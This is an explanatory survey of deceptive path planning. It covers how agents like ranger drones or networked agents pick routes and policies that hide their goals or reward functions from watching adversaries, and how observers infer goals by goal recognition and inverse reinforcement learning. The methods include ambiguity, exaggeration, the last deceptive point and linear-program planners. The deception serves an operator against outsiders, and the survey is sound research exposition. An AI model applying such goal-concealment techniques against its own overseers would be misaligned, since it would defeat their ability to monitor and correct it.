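# Deceptive Planning: How an Autonomous Agent Can Conceal Sensitive Information from Adversaries Who Watch It

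## What can an agent's behaviour reveal, and what counts as deceiving the observer?

Deceptive planning is a branch of automated decision-making in which an agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a network controller, chooses actions to do its job while trying to keep an observer from learning something the job would otherwise reveal. The problem arises because an agent's behaviour carries information about its purpose. For example, anyone who follows a delivery van for long enough learns where its depot is.

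Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, use wildlife protection as their leading example. Forest rangers patrol where the animals are in order to monitor them, so poachers can find the herds by watching the patrols. The rangers therefore have to monitor the animals and mislead the poachers with the same patrols.

The case is somewhat idealised. Poachers do respond to patrols. *Comparing law enforcement monitoring data and research data* (Harmsen, 2021) found that patrols in Kenya were predictable enough for poachers to evade. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found that heavier patrolling in one region of Uganda deterred poaching there in the next period and moved the poachers to neighbouring regions. But neither result shows that poachers infer where the animals are from the rangers'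 routes, and the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that poachers strike often and generally do little surveillance beforehand. An adversary who records many routes and runs an inference algorithm on them is easier to imagine in military and network settings, where the same problem arises.

Encryption can protect the rangers' radio orders and the files in their planning software, but a poacher at the edge of the forest can still see the patrol. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, point out that a user often cannot stop other people from physically observing a system. Their example is a self-driving car whose daily trips show when its owner is away from home and whom the owner visits.

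Even where there are messages to encrypt, encryption hides their content but not the traffic itself. According to J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley's *Cheating and Deception* (1982, reissued 1991), General Patton's deception planners faced this problem in 1944, when the Third Army moved north to relieve Bastogne. They knew that the volume of radio traffic alone would show the Germans that Patton was moving, so they sent movement orders to five "armies", only one of which was real, and left the Germans to guess which orders to believe.

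### What may need protecting

The simplest secret for an agent to keep is its destination. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a road that goes some way towards all of them.

A reward function, the set of numbers that encodes what the agent is trying to achieve, is a more general secret than a destination, which is the special case where the agent is rewarded only on arrival. The rangers' reward function records how much each part of the forest matters to them. Chirra and colleagues add the example of an urban police force that values each district by factors such as its crime rate and wealth, and has reason to keep those values secret.

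The secret an agent wants to conceal may be a state, such as where it is now or where it started. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu in which the agent earns its reward only while the observer believes it is somewhere else. A drone may want to hide its launch site from an adversary who spots it in mid-flight.

A task specification covers the whole course of the behaviour, for instance "inspect both bridges, then return, and never cross the river". A single destination cannot describe such a task, and researchers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Finally, where several agents act together, the secret may be which of them matters. In the simulated network of Kim and colleagues, one or two of five agents do the important work. The others are decoys whose rewards are 1% of the real agents' rewards, and the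 adversary wants to know which agent to attack.

### States, policies and occupancy measures

Much of the research models the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

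Suppose a drone guards a park with two sites, a ridge and a waterhole. It starts on the ridge, and every hour it either stays or flies to the other site. The rhinos are at the waterhole, so the reward function gives 1 for each hour there and 0 for each hour on the ridge. With γ = 0.5, a reward counts in full in the first hour, half in the second and a quarter in the third. A drone that flies to the waterhole at once and stays there has a return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. No other policy has a higher return or reveals the rhinos' location more clearly.

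Now let the drone toss a coin each hour on the ridge to decide whether to leave, and stay at the waterhole once it gets there. Its occupancy measure is a table of the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = Σₙ γⁿ⁻¹ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The drone is on the ridge with probability 1 in the first hour, 1/2 in the second and 1/4 in the third. After discounting, these add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, which the coin splits evenly, giving 2/3 to staying on the ridge and 2/3 to leaving it. The table's entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, so the remaining 2/3 is for staying at the waterhole. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives a return of 2/3, a third less than the drone would get without the coin.

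A policy determines its occupancy measure, because one can run the process forward and count, as above. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. To recover it, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

For leaving the ridge, this gives (2/3) / (4/3) = 1/2, the same probability as the coin flip. The division is undefined where the total is zero, so the table determines the policy only in states that the agent visits. If a drone never leaves the ridge, neither the table nor watching the drone would show what it would do at the waterhole.

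Not every table of numbers is possible, because the drone must fly to the waterhole before it can be there. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting in it plus γ times the discounted arrivals. For the waterhole, this gives 0 + 0.5 × (2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3, which matches its discounted visits.

This table is useful for planning because the return is a weighted sum of its entries. Planners can use standard optimisation methods to find the best table, then derive the policy from it. An observer who records many runs is in effect estimating the same table, so Kim and colleagues build their deception by altering it. Chirra and colleagues multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the total is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which makes no substantive difference.

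### Hiding and misleading

The literature's main distinction, between hiding the real and showing the false, comes from military writing. Bell and Whaley defined deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and sorted every case into one of these two categories. An armed ship that passes for a small freighter hides the real, and so do Patton's five sets of orders, which confuse an observer who knows that something is there. Rubber tanks show the false, as does a bird that feigns injury to draw a predator away from its nest. Computer scientists call these two categories dissimulation and simulation, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) still uses Whaley's scheme to classify deception by AI agents in simulated social settings.

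Showing the false and hiding the real overlap. According to Bell and Whaley, all showing involves hiding, but hiding almost never involves showing. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of conjuring tricks, derives the first half of that claim, provided that the spectator believes what is shown. For example, a magician who convinces a spectator that a coin is in the left hand also conceals that it is in the right. Bell and Whaley classify decoys as showing the false, while *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) classifies them as hiding the real, because network defenders use fake machines mostly to conceal the real one.

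Sorting deceptions by their effect on the observer's beliefs is cleaner. Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, a thesis on US Army practice, takes this division from Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who separated deception that increases ambiguity from deception that reduces it by making one wrong alternative attractive. Hiding is the first kind. If poachers are weighing three sites, it pushes the probability they give each site towards one third. Misleading is the second kind, and pushes them towards, say, 90% for a site with no animals.

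Monroe explains that an uncertain opponent tends to delay or to spread forces over every possibility, while a misled one concentrates them in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues prefer misleading the opponent because uncertainty may not deter anyone. For example, a burglar who does not know exactly when the owner leaves and returns may still pick an hour when the house is empty.

Kim and colleagues define three types of deception. All three concern the goal states, which are the states with the highest reward.

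- Diversionary deception makes the observer's conclusion about the goal states wrong in any way at all.
- Targeted deception makes the observer settle on one particular false set of goal states, which the operator has picked in advance.
- Equivocal deception makes the observer find the real goal states and a chosen false set equally likely.

Suppose the park also has a meadow. Diversionary deception succeeds if the poachers settle on either the ridge or the meadow. Targeted deception with the ridge as its decoy succeeds only if they settle on the ridge. Equivocal deception succeeds if they cannot choose between the ridge and the waterhole. It relies on a decoy, but its effect on the poachers' beliefs makes it a form of hiding.

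These definitions depend only on what the observer believes, whether or not the observer has anything to lose. Under Monroe's stricter test, deception must lead its target to act, or fail to act, against the target's own interests. The stricter test fits the rangers' purpose better, because a policy can meet the belief-based definitions without protecting any rhinos. For example, poachers may wrongly believe that the rhinos are on the ridge but lay snares everywhere anyway. The belief-based test is easier to build into a planning problem because it does not require a model of what the adversary wants.

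### The threat model

Whether a policy deceives depends on who is watching. A patrol pattern that fools a poacher who counts rangers may not fool one who knows that the rangers expect to be counted. Every result in this field therefore rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about the adversary. That adversary is an outsider whom the agent deceives on its operator's behalf. Deceiving the operator is a different problem because, as Kim and colleagues note of supervisors, the operator can compare the agent's behaviour with a policy it was told to follow.

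Studies differ in what they assume the observer sees. Liu and colleagues aim to deceive over a single run, while Kim and colleagues assume an adversary who records every state and action in 500 runs of 500 steps each. Chirra and colleagues argue that methods designed to deceive on one path can reveal the reward function over many. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) relies on an observer who misses things.

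The observer in these models commonly knows the map and how actions change the state, but the models differ in what it knows about the secret. Liu and colleagues give the observer a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, since an opponent in a strategic setting usually has some idea of the likely goals. Chirra and colleagues assume no such list, so the observer has to search among all possible reward functions. A short list makes the observer's work easier, but the planner can also learn from it which decoys the observer would find plausible.

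The most convenient assumption is that the observer suspects nothing. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) models the adversary as a passive onlooker who expects agents to take an optimal path. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, likewise assumes that the behaviour is not meant to deceive. The result is an odd adversary, who observes closely and understands statistics but never suspects deception. Some researchers have considered more sophisticated observers. Liu and colleagues tested their agents on 69 people who were not naive about deception, Chirra and colleagues tried two versions of IRL for an observer who knows that the agent is deceiving it, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies an observer who can learn over repeated encounters. Kim and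 colleagues leave adversaries who expect deception to future work.

The last assumption is about whether the observer can act. A passive observer does nothing that affects the agent while it watches and infers. In Kim and colleagues' network, the adversary attacks the agent it judges most important, but only after finishing its inference. Poachers who block a trail, or cut a fence to see which way the rangers run, are not passive, and a patrol plan that assumes they are may fail.

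## How does an observer infer a goal or a reward from behaviour?

An observer with a short list of candidate goals can use goal recognition, which compares how well each goal explains the agent's path so far. An observer without a list has to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from the agent's behaviour. Both methods rely on the agent being at least roughly efficient, because random movements would carry no information about its purpose.

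### Measuring the detour

A van driver heading for the harbour has no reason to drive inland, so every kilometre inland makes the harbour a less likely destination. Cost-based goal recognition applies this reasoning: it calculates how large a detour the observed path would be for each candidate goal.

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) uses an agent's detours to give each goal a probability. Their 2009 method accepted a goal only if the path so far lay on an optimal route to it, so a small detour could rule out every goal. In their example, an agent strays across an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals. The 2009 method rejects all six, while the 2010 method rates three goals most likely until step 3, two after step 7, and only the true goal after step 11.

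The 2010 method is slow because it solves two planning problems for every goal. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that a simpler measure gives the same cost difference in all but one special case:

detour(G) = cost of the cheapest path to G through the observed places − cost of the cheapest path to G from the start

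Bayes' rule converts detours into beliefs. It multiplies the observer's prior belief in each goal, P(G), by the probability that an agent with that goal would have taken this path, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If that probability falls exponentially with the detour, the rule becomes:

P(G | path) = P(G) · exp(−detour(G)/α) / Σ_G′ P(G′) · exp(−detour(G′)/α)

The number α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. When α is small, even a short detour counts heavily against a goal.

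### The calculation on a grid

Suppose a drone starts at (0, 0) and flies one cell up, down, left or right per step. Each step adds 1 to the length of its path. Its true goal A is at (4, 4) and a decoy B is at (−4, 4), both 8 steps from the start. The observer considers A and B equally likely to be the goal.

The drone flies one step right, to (1, 0). A is now 7 steps away, which makes the whole trip 8 steps, so the detour is 0. B is now 9 steps away, which makes the whole trip 10 steps, so the detour is 2. With α = 1, the observer's belief in A is

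1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

A different prior would change the answer. An observer who initially thought B was three times as likely as A would now assign A a probability of 0.71.

If the drone had flown up instead, it would have come one step closer to both goals, and the observer's belief would have stayed at 0.5. Between the start and the goals, only the drone's horizontal position matters. Each column to the right of the centre line adds 2 to B's detour relative to A's:

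| Belief in A | Centre line | 1 column right | 2 columns right | 3 columns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| α = 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

An observer with a very large α expects the agent to move almost at random, so it learns almost nothing from the agent's movements and is hard to mislead.

The agent's route to its current cell does not affect the observer's belief. A drone that flies right and then back left has added two steps to its path whichever goal it has, so the extra steps cancel out when the observer compares the goals, and the belief returns to 0.5. Masters and Sardina proved that an observer who knows the starting point needs only the agent's current location to rank the goals. In their example, airport security could work out in advance how suspicious each spot in the terminal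 is for a passenger who came in by a given door, and would not have to track anyone's route.

They also give a formula for how close the agent must be to a goal for that goal to be certain to be the most likely one. For two goals, this distance is half of (the distance between the goals + the distance from the start to this goal − the distance from the start to the other goal). On the grid this is (8 + 8 − 8)/2 = 4. Once the drone is fewer than four steps from A, A is the more likely goal, whatever the drone did earlier. This limits every attempt to disguise a destination from this kind of observer.

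Ignoring the route also discards evidence. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that a passenger who zigzags between gates gets the same probabilities as one who walks straight to the same spot, although the zigzagging should affect them. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, they found that cost-based systems give counter-intuitive results even when an agent is only slightly irrational, and proposed a measure of how rational its behaviour has been.

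### Counting every route

The figure of 0.88 takes only the best path to each goal into account. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model an observer who considers all of them. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming no more regularity in the agent's behaviour than the evidence requires. Their observer expects an agent that keeps its costs low but otherwise chooses as randomly as it can, with α setting the balance. It follows that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, and the observer's belief is

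P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp((V_G(current state) − V_G(start)) / α)

Here V_G(s) is the value of being in state s for an agent with goal G. It is roughly the negative of the cost of reaching G, adjusted for the number of routes available. The paper's printed formula omits the division by α, but its formula for the agent's policy includes it, so the two agree only when α = 1. The version above restores the division.

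On the grid, counting routes makes a large difference to the observer's belief. There are 70 shortest routes from the start to each goal. From (1, 0) there are 35 shortest routes to A and 126 to B, because B is farther away and can be reached in more ways. If the observer counts all of these, the belief in A falls from 0.88 to 0.67. Counting longer routes as well would change it again. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that considering only the best plan is an approximation, and a reasonable one when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones. That condition does not hold on a grid with unit costs and α = 1.

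Ramírez and Geffner's own formula gives a third figure, 0.81, because it compares the best plan that includes the step right with the best plan that avoids it. That comparison matters most when a goal lies straight ahead. If we add a goal C at (0, 4) and the drone flies one step up, that step is on a shortest path to all three goals, so the simple detour formula leaves each goal's probability at one third. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives C a probability of 0.47, because a drone bound for C had no other efficient first move, while a drone bound for A or B could have flown sideways.

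After the step right, all three calculations favour A, but to different degrees. A planner that wanted to keep the observer's belief in A below 0.7 would succeed against one of these observers and fail against the other two. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows the observer's costs and α, and they leave the effect of getting these wrong to future work.

### From destinations to reward functions

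Path costs are a natural measure for an agent that is travelling somewhere, but less so for one that collects rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues replace them with Q-values. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For each candidate reward function r, the observer adds up how much each observed action fell short of the best one available:

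Δ_r(path) = Σ [Q_r(s, a) − maxₐ′ Q_r(s, a′)]

A path that is optimal for r scores 0, and any other path scores below 0. The observer's belief in r is proportional to P(r) · exp(Δ_r). The paper's formula prints the prior outside the fraction, so the beliefs do not add up to 1. Including the prior in every term of the fraction corrects this.

On the grid, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, flying right is optimal for A, but its Q-value for B is 2 below that of the best action, so the observer's belief in A is again 0.88. The advantage of Q-values is that they also work when actions have uncertain results or rewards are spread over many states.

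However, Liu and colleagues' formula has no α, so the observer's belief depends on the units used for cost. If each step cost 10 instead of 1, the drone would behave the same way, but the observer's belief in A would rise from 0.88 to almost 1.

People are also less precise than the formula at inferring goals. In tests by Liu and colleagues, participants saw part of an agent's path and guessed its destination. They were less accurate than a simple recognition algorithm, even when the agent took the direct route. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random. Knowing that the agent might be deceptive may have led them to distrust honest paths.

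### Recognisers that learn from data

The methods described so far compare the agent with an ideal one, but real agents have habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north. If this person sets off east, a cost-based observer considers the shop and the workplace equally likely, because an efficient route to either could start that way. An observer who has watched the person's earlier walks knows that the workplace is more likely.

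Their system learns one policy for each goal from recorded trips. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the actions in a new path. When the agents had consistent habits, the system recognised their goals almost perfectly, while a method that assumed optimal behaviour scored 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Recognising the goal early remained difficult. In one set of grid tests with six candidate goals, the versions of the system scored between 0.42 and 0.47 after 10% of the path, while the older method scored 0.31. After 30%, the version that imitates recorded actions scored 0.84. With four goals, it scored 1.0, and a version built on IRL scored 0.80.

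This kind of observer needs past trips labelled with their true destinations, which an adversary may not have. An adversary that has them can identify a goal from a detour that the agent always takes on the way to it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* therefore uses a neural network as its observer and retrains it between encounters.

Language models can recognise goals without being trained on the task. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The problems included stacking blocks and delivering packages. The researchers compared the models with a conventional method that looks for landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must take.

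| Share of problems where the true goal was among the top choices | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% is partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted any set of joint favourites as correct if it included the true goal. GPT-OSS-20B named about five goals, while the landmark method named one or two. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, so it was probably relying on general ideas about which goals are likely. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's best model at the time of the test, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-OSS-20B is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so an adversary can now have a usable goal recogniser without building one.

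Goals are harder to infer for groups of agents because the observer may not know which agents are working together. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) treats each possible division of the agents into teams, with a goal for each team, as a hypothesis. A trained policy scores how well each hypothesis explains the agents' actions, and a search procedure keeps the best hypotheses as more steps are observed. The method assumes that the observer sees every agent's position and action.

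### Inferring a reward function without a list

Kim and colleagues model their adversary with three IRL algorithms, all of which describe behaviour by its features. A feature is anything about a state or action that might matter to the agent, such as being at a waterhole.

In apprenticeship learning, the observer looks for a reward function whose best policy produces the same feature totals as the agent's behaviour. For example, the drone from the park starts on the ridge and flies straight to the waterhole. The discount factor is 0.5, and the observer uses two features, an hour on the ridge and an hour at the waterhole.

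1. The observer averages the discounted totals over the recorded runs. They come to 1 for the ridge and 1 for the waterhole.
2. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, say one that never leaves the ridge. Its totals are 2 and 0.
3. The difference between the two sets of totals becomes the estimated reward, which is 1 − 2 = −1 for each hour on the ridge and 1 − 0 = 1 for each hour at the waterhole.
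4. The algorithm finds the best policy for this reward. That policy flies straight to the waterhole, and its totals are 1 and 1. They match the drone's, so the algorithm stops.

In larger problems, the totals rarely match this early, so the algorithm blends the new policy with the earlier ones to get as close as it can to the agent's totals. It uses the remaining difference as its next reward estimate and repeats the process until the difference is small enough.

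Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same model of behaviour as Savas and colleagues' observer, in which the agent usually takes high-reward paths but sometimes takes others. It looks for the reward function that makes the recorded runs most probable. Suppose a poacher records 100 two-hour flights that all start on the ridge. In 90 of them the drone spends the second hour at the waterhole, and in 10 it stays on the ridge. If w is the reward for an hour at the waterhole and r the reward for an hour on the ridge, the model predicts that the drone leaves with probability

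eʷ / (eʷ + eʳ)

The algorithm might begin with w = r, which predicts 50 departures. The poacher saw 90, so the algorithm raises w, lowers r and predicts again. It stops when the prediction reaches 90, which happens at w − r = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The procedure is the same with more states and features. In each round, the algorithm calculates how often an agent with the current reward function would visit each state and take each action, compares the resulting feature totals with the recorded ones, and adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference.

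Both algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Deep maximum-entropy IRL replaces the sum with a neural network, so it can represent a reward that depends on combinations of features, such as being at the waterhole at night. It trains the network to reduce the same difference between recorded and predicted totals.

The agent therefore controls the evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that all three algorithms learn about the agent from its recorded feature totals, which depend on how often it visits each state and takes each action. If the drone left the ridge on only 50 of the 100 flights, the poacher's algorithm would stop at w = r, which gives the two sites the same value. Chirra and colleagues use maximum causal entropy IRL, a version that allows for actions with random results and also takes the agent's occupancy measure as input.

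Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can be very effective against an agent that doesn't try to deceive. Kim and colleagues tested a network of one important agent and four decoys. The adversary used deep IRL to estimate each agent's rewards in four security conditions, scored each agent by a weighted sum of those estimates, and chose the agent with the highest score. It found the important agent in all 100 trials. The conditions favoured the adversary, because it had a very long record of behaviour and the decoys' rewards were much smaller than the important agent's.

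### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL cannot identify a unique reward function, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. The poacher's calculation determined only the difference w − r, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit the flights as well as 102.2 and 100. In apprenticeship learning, the algorithm recovered rewards of 1 and −1 when the true ones were 1 and 0. If an agent always behaves optimally, doubling all its rewards doesn't change what it does. Setting all the rewards to zero also fits any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal.

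Some of this ambiguity is harmless to an adversary. Rewards of 1 and −1 identify the waterhole as clearly as rewards of 1 and 0. But other differences can mislead the adversary. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the waterhole, 0.5 for a meadow and 0 for the ridge, and a poacher infers 1, 0 and 0.5. The drone's best policy is to go to the waterhole under both sets of rewards, so the poacher may never discover the mistake by watching it. If rangers close off the waterhole, the poacher will go to the ridge and miss the animals in the meadow.

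Chirra and colleagues use this distinction to grade recovered reward functions. The best ones rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function, from most to least valuable. Weaker ones match it only on which policies are optimal, as in the meadow example. The weakest get even the optimal policies wrong. An adversary who has the full ranking knows the agent's second and third choices as well as its first.

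### Scoring a recovered reward

Checking every possible policy is impractical, so Chirra and colleagues use three scores. The simplest is the Pearson correlation between the true and recovered rewards across all states and actions. It is 1 if one set of rewards is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 if the multiple is negative, and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

Correlation can be a very misleading measure of an observer's accuracy when the true and inferred reward functions reward the same behaviour at different moments. Suppose the park drone's true reward is 1 for every hour at the waterhole, while the observer infers a reward of 1 for flying to the waterhole, 0 for staying there and −1 for flying away. With a discount factor of 0.5, every policy that starts on the ridge has the same return under both functions. Yet their correlation is −0.71, so the observer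 would appear to have inferred nearly the opposite of the true reward function.

The equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC) distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this. It first converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes differences of timing, then calculates their correlation ρ and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

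The two waterhole rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, opposite reward functions have a distance of 1, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.71. A deceiver who raises the distance to 0.7 therefore leaves the observer with an estimate roughly as good as a random guess.

The third score measures how much true reward the best policy for the recovered reward function would collect. A high score means that the observer has learned where the valuable states are, even if many of the details are wrong. The poacher who confused the ridge with the meadow would get the maximum score, because the policy still leads to the waterhole. This score matters most to an operator worried about a single attack on the most valuable site. If the adversary might have to fall back on a second choice, the EPIC distance is more informative.

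## How can an agent hide or disguise where it is going?

An agent can conceal its destination by taking a route that would suit several destinations equally well, which researchers call ambiguity. It can also head for a false destination before turning towards the real one, which they call exaggeration. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes an earlier system of each kind. In the first, reconnaissance drones fly over every road that could carry military traffic, so their flights do not show which road the ground forces will take. In the second, robots modelled on squirrels visit empty food caches while a competitor may be watching. These robots kept their food longer than robots that did not deceive.

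### The last deceptive point

Neither method can hide the goal to the end, because the observer sees where the agent stops. Masters and Sardina therefore measure how close an agent can get to its goal before its path reveals it. They call a step deceptive if the observer considers some other goal at least as likely as the true one, and truthful otherwise. The last deceptive point is where the agent takes its last deceptive step.

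Suppose one agent deceives the observer for 312 steps and then has 200 left, while another deceives it for 203 steps and then has 10 left. Masters and Sardina rate the second agent as the better deceiver because it gets much closer to its goal before the observer works it out. Counting the steps before the last deceptive point would instead favor an agent that flies in circles around a decoy.

The distance formula from the previous section limits how late this point can come. For a true goal A and a decoy B, the last deceptive point can be no closer to A than

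r = (d(A, B) + d(start, A) − d(start, B)) / 2

where d is the length of the shortest path between two places. The reason is as follows. At a deceptive point n, the detour for B is no longer than the detour for A, so d(n, B) − d(start, B) ≤ d(n, A) − d(start, A). But n cannot be close to both goals, because d(n, A) and d(n, B) must add up to at least d(A, B). Combining the two conditions gives the formula. If there are several decoys, the agent can use the one that gives the smallest r.

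The decoy's position therefore matters a great deal. On the grid, with A at (4, 4) and B at (−4, 4), r is 4. If the decoy were at (6, 4), two cells beyond A, r would be (2 + 8 − 10)/2 = 0, and the drone could fly all the way to A with the decoy still looking just as likely. If the decoy were at (0, −8), directly behind the start, r would be 8, and any step that brought the drone closer to A would reveal A as its goal.

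### Four routes on the grid

With B back at (−4, 4) and α = 1, the drone could take any of these routes to A:

| Route | Steps | Lowest belief in A | Steps after the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 4, up 4 | 8 | 0.50 (at the start) | 8 |
| Up 4, right 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Left 1, up 4, right 5 | 10 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Left 4, up 4 to B, right 8 | 16 | below 0.001 | 4 |

Flying up first adds no distance, and it keeps the observer's belief in A at 0.5 for half the route.

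Stepping left first adds two steps and lowers the observer's belief in A to 0.12. The belief stays there for five steps, returns to 0.5 when the drone reaches (0, 4), and then rises as it does on the route that goes up first. As the formula implies, both routes end with the same four revealing steps, because (0, 4) is four steps from A. Flying all the way to B first doubles the length of the trip and still leaves those four steps exposed.

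On this grid, a longer route lowers the observer's belief in the true goal further, but doesn't keep it low for any more of the final approach. The extra steps may still be worth taking if the adversary has to send a team to one of the goals while the drone is on its way. With a belief of 0.5 in the true goal, the adversary would choose correctly half the time, but with a belief of 0.12 it would probably send the team to B, the wrong goal.

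### Masters and Sardina's strategies

The best route is harder to find on a map with obstacles. Masters and Sardina tested four ways to choose a route. The simplest is to go to the decoy and then to the true goal. The other three aim for a target point, a deceptive location about as close to the true goal as the formula allows. On the grid, this point is (0, 4). The agent can take the shortest path to the target, take a path that leans towards the decoy wherever there is a choice, or take the shortest path that avoids all truthful locations.

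They ran each strategy on 50 problems using maps from video games, with three extra goals placed at random on each. Since every path is truthful close to the goal, they checked only the part before that:

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive 10% of the way | Deceptive 50% of the way | Deceptive 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
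| Shortest path to the target | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Truthful locations excluded | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Excluding truthful locations deceived the observer on every path and made the trip only 15% longer than the shortest path, whereas going to the decoy first made it 74% longer. Computing a path that excludes truthful locations took thousands of times as long as computing the shortest path, mainly because the program worked out the observer's beliefs during the search. An operator who uses the same map repeatedly could calculate those beliefs once in advance. Halfway along, 40% of the honest paths were still deceptive by accident, because an efficient route to one goal is often an efficient route to another.

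The 100% scores are less impressive because the planner and the test used essentially the same model of the observer. A person might see through some of these paths. Masters and Sardina point out that when an agent reaches the decoy and keeps going, a human observer can tell that the decoy was not its goal. The automated observer ignores the route, so it remains deceived until the agent comes near the true goal.

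Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, object that the last deceptive point is too narrow a target because it uses only one decoy and the planner cannot limit the path's length. They instead give every location a deception score and search for the path with the highest total score within a distance limit. Because the total grows with every step, this method can reward pointless movement. On an 11 × 11 grid, their version of hiding produced a path that looped near the start and was not deceptive for the last two-fifths of its length.

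### Planning with a linear program

Savas and colleagues also score every location, but their method minimizes the score, so extra steps do not improve it. The method handles actions with uncertain results and finds the best policy for the whole task at once.

The cost of a state s depends on what the observer would believe if it saw the agent there. For exaggeration, it is

f(s) = 1 + P(true goal | s) − P(likeliest decoy | s)

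This is 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy and 2 when it is certain of the truth. For ambiguity, the cost adds up the differences between the probabilities of every pair of goals:

f(s) = Σ_G Σ_G′ |P(G | s) − P(G′ | s)|

This is 0 when all the goals look equally likely. In both cases the goal states have a cost of 0. The planner can also multiply f(s) by γₐ^T(s), where T(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s and γₐ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γₐ lowers the cost of states far from the start, so the agent takes longer detours. The result is the final cost, g(s).

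The planner then chooses x(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. This is the occupancy measure from the first section without the discounting. The linear program is:

minimise Σ g(s) · x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) − Σ_s′,ₐ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a) = 1 if s is the start, and 0 for every other state
- Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) = R_max
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, except the start, which it must leave once more than it enters. This rule applies to every state that is not a goal and from which the agent can still reach one. In the second constraint, r(s, a) is the probability that action a leads directly from s to the true goal, and R_max is the highest probability of reaching that goal under any policy. This constraint lets the agent take a detour, but not reduce its chance of reaching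 the true goal below R_max. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy, as before.

The problem is linear because the observer's belief depends only on the agent's starting point and current state, so the planner can calculate g(s) for every state in advance and treat it as a fixed number. If the observer also took the agent's route into account, the same state would have different values of g on different paths, and this program would no longer work as it stands.

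Here are the total costs of some routes on the grid, with γₐ = 1. They use the simple detour formula for the observer's beliefs. Savas and colleagues' route-counting version would give somewhat different numbers.

| Route | Steps | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 4, up 4 | 8 | 14.7 | 13.4 |
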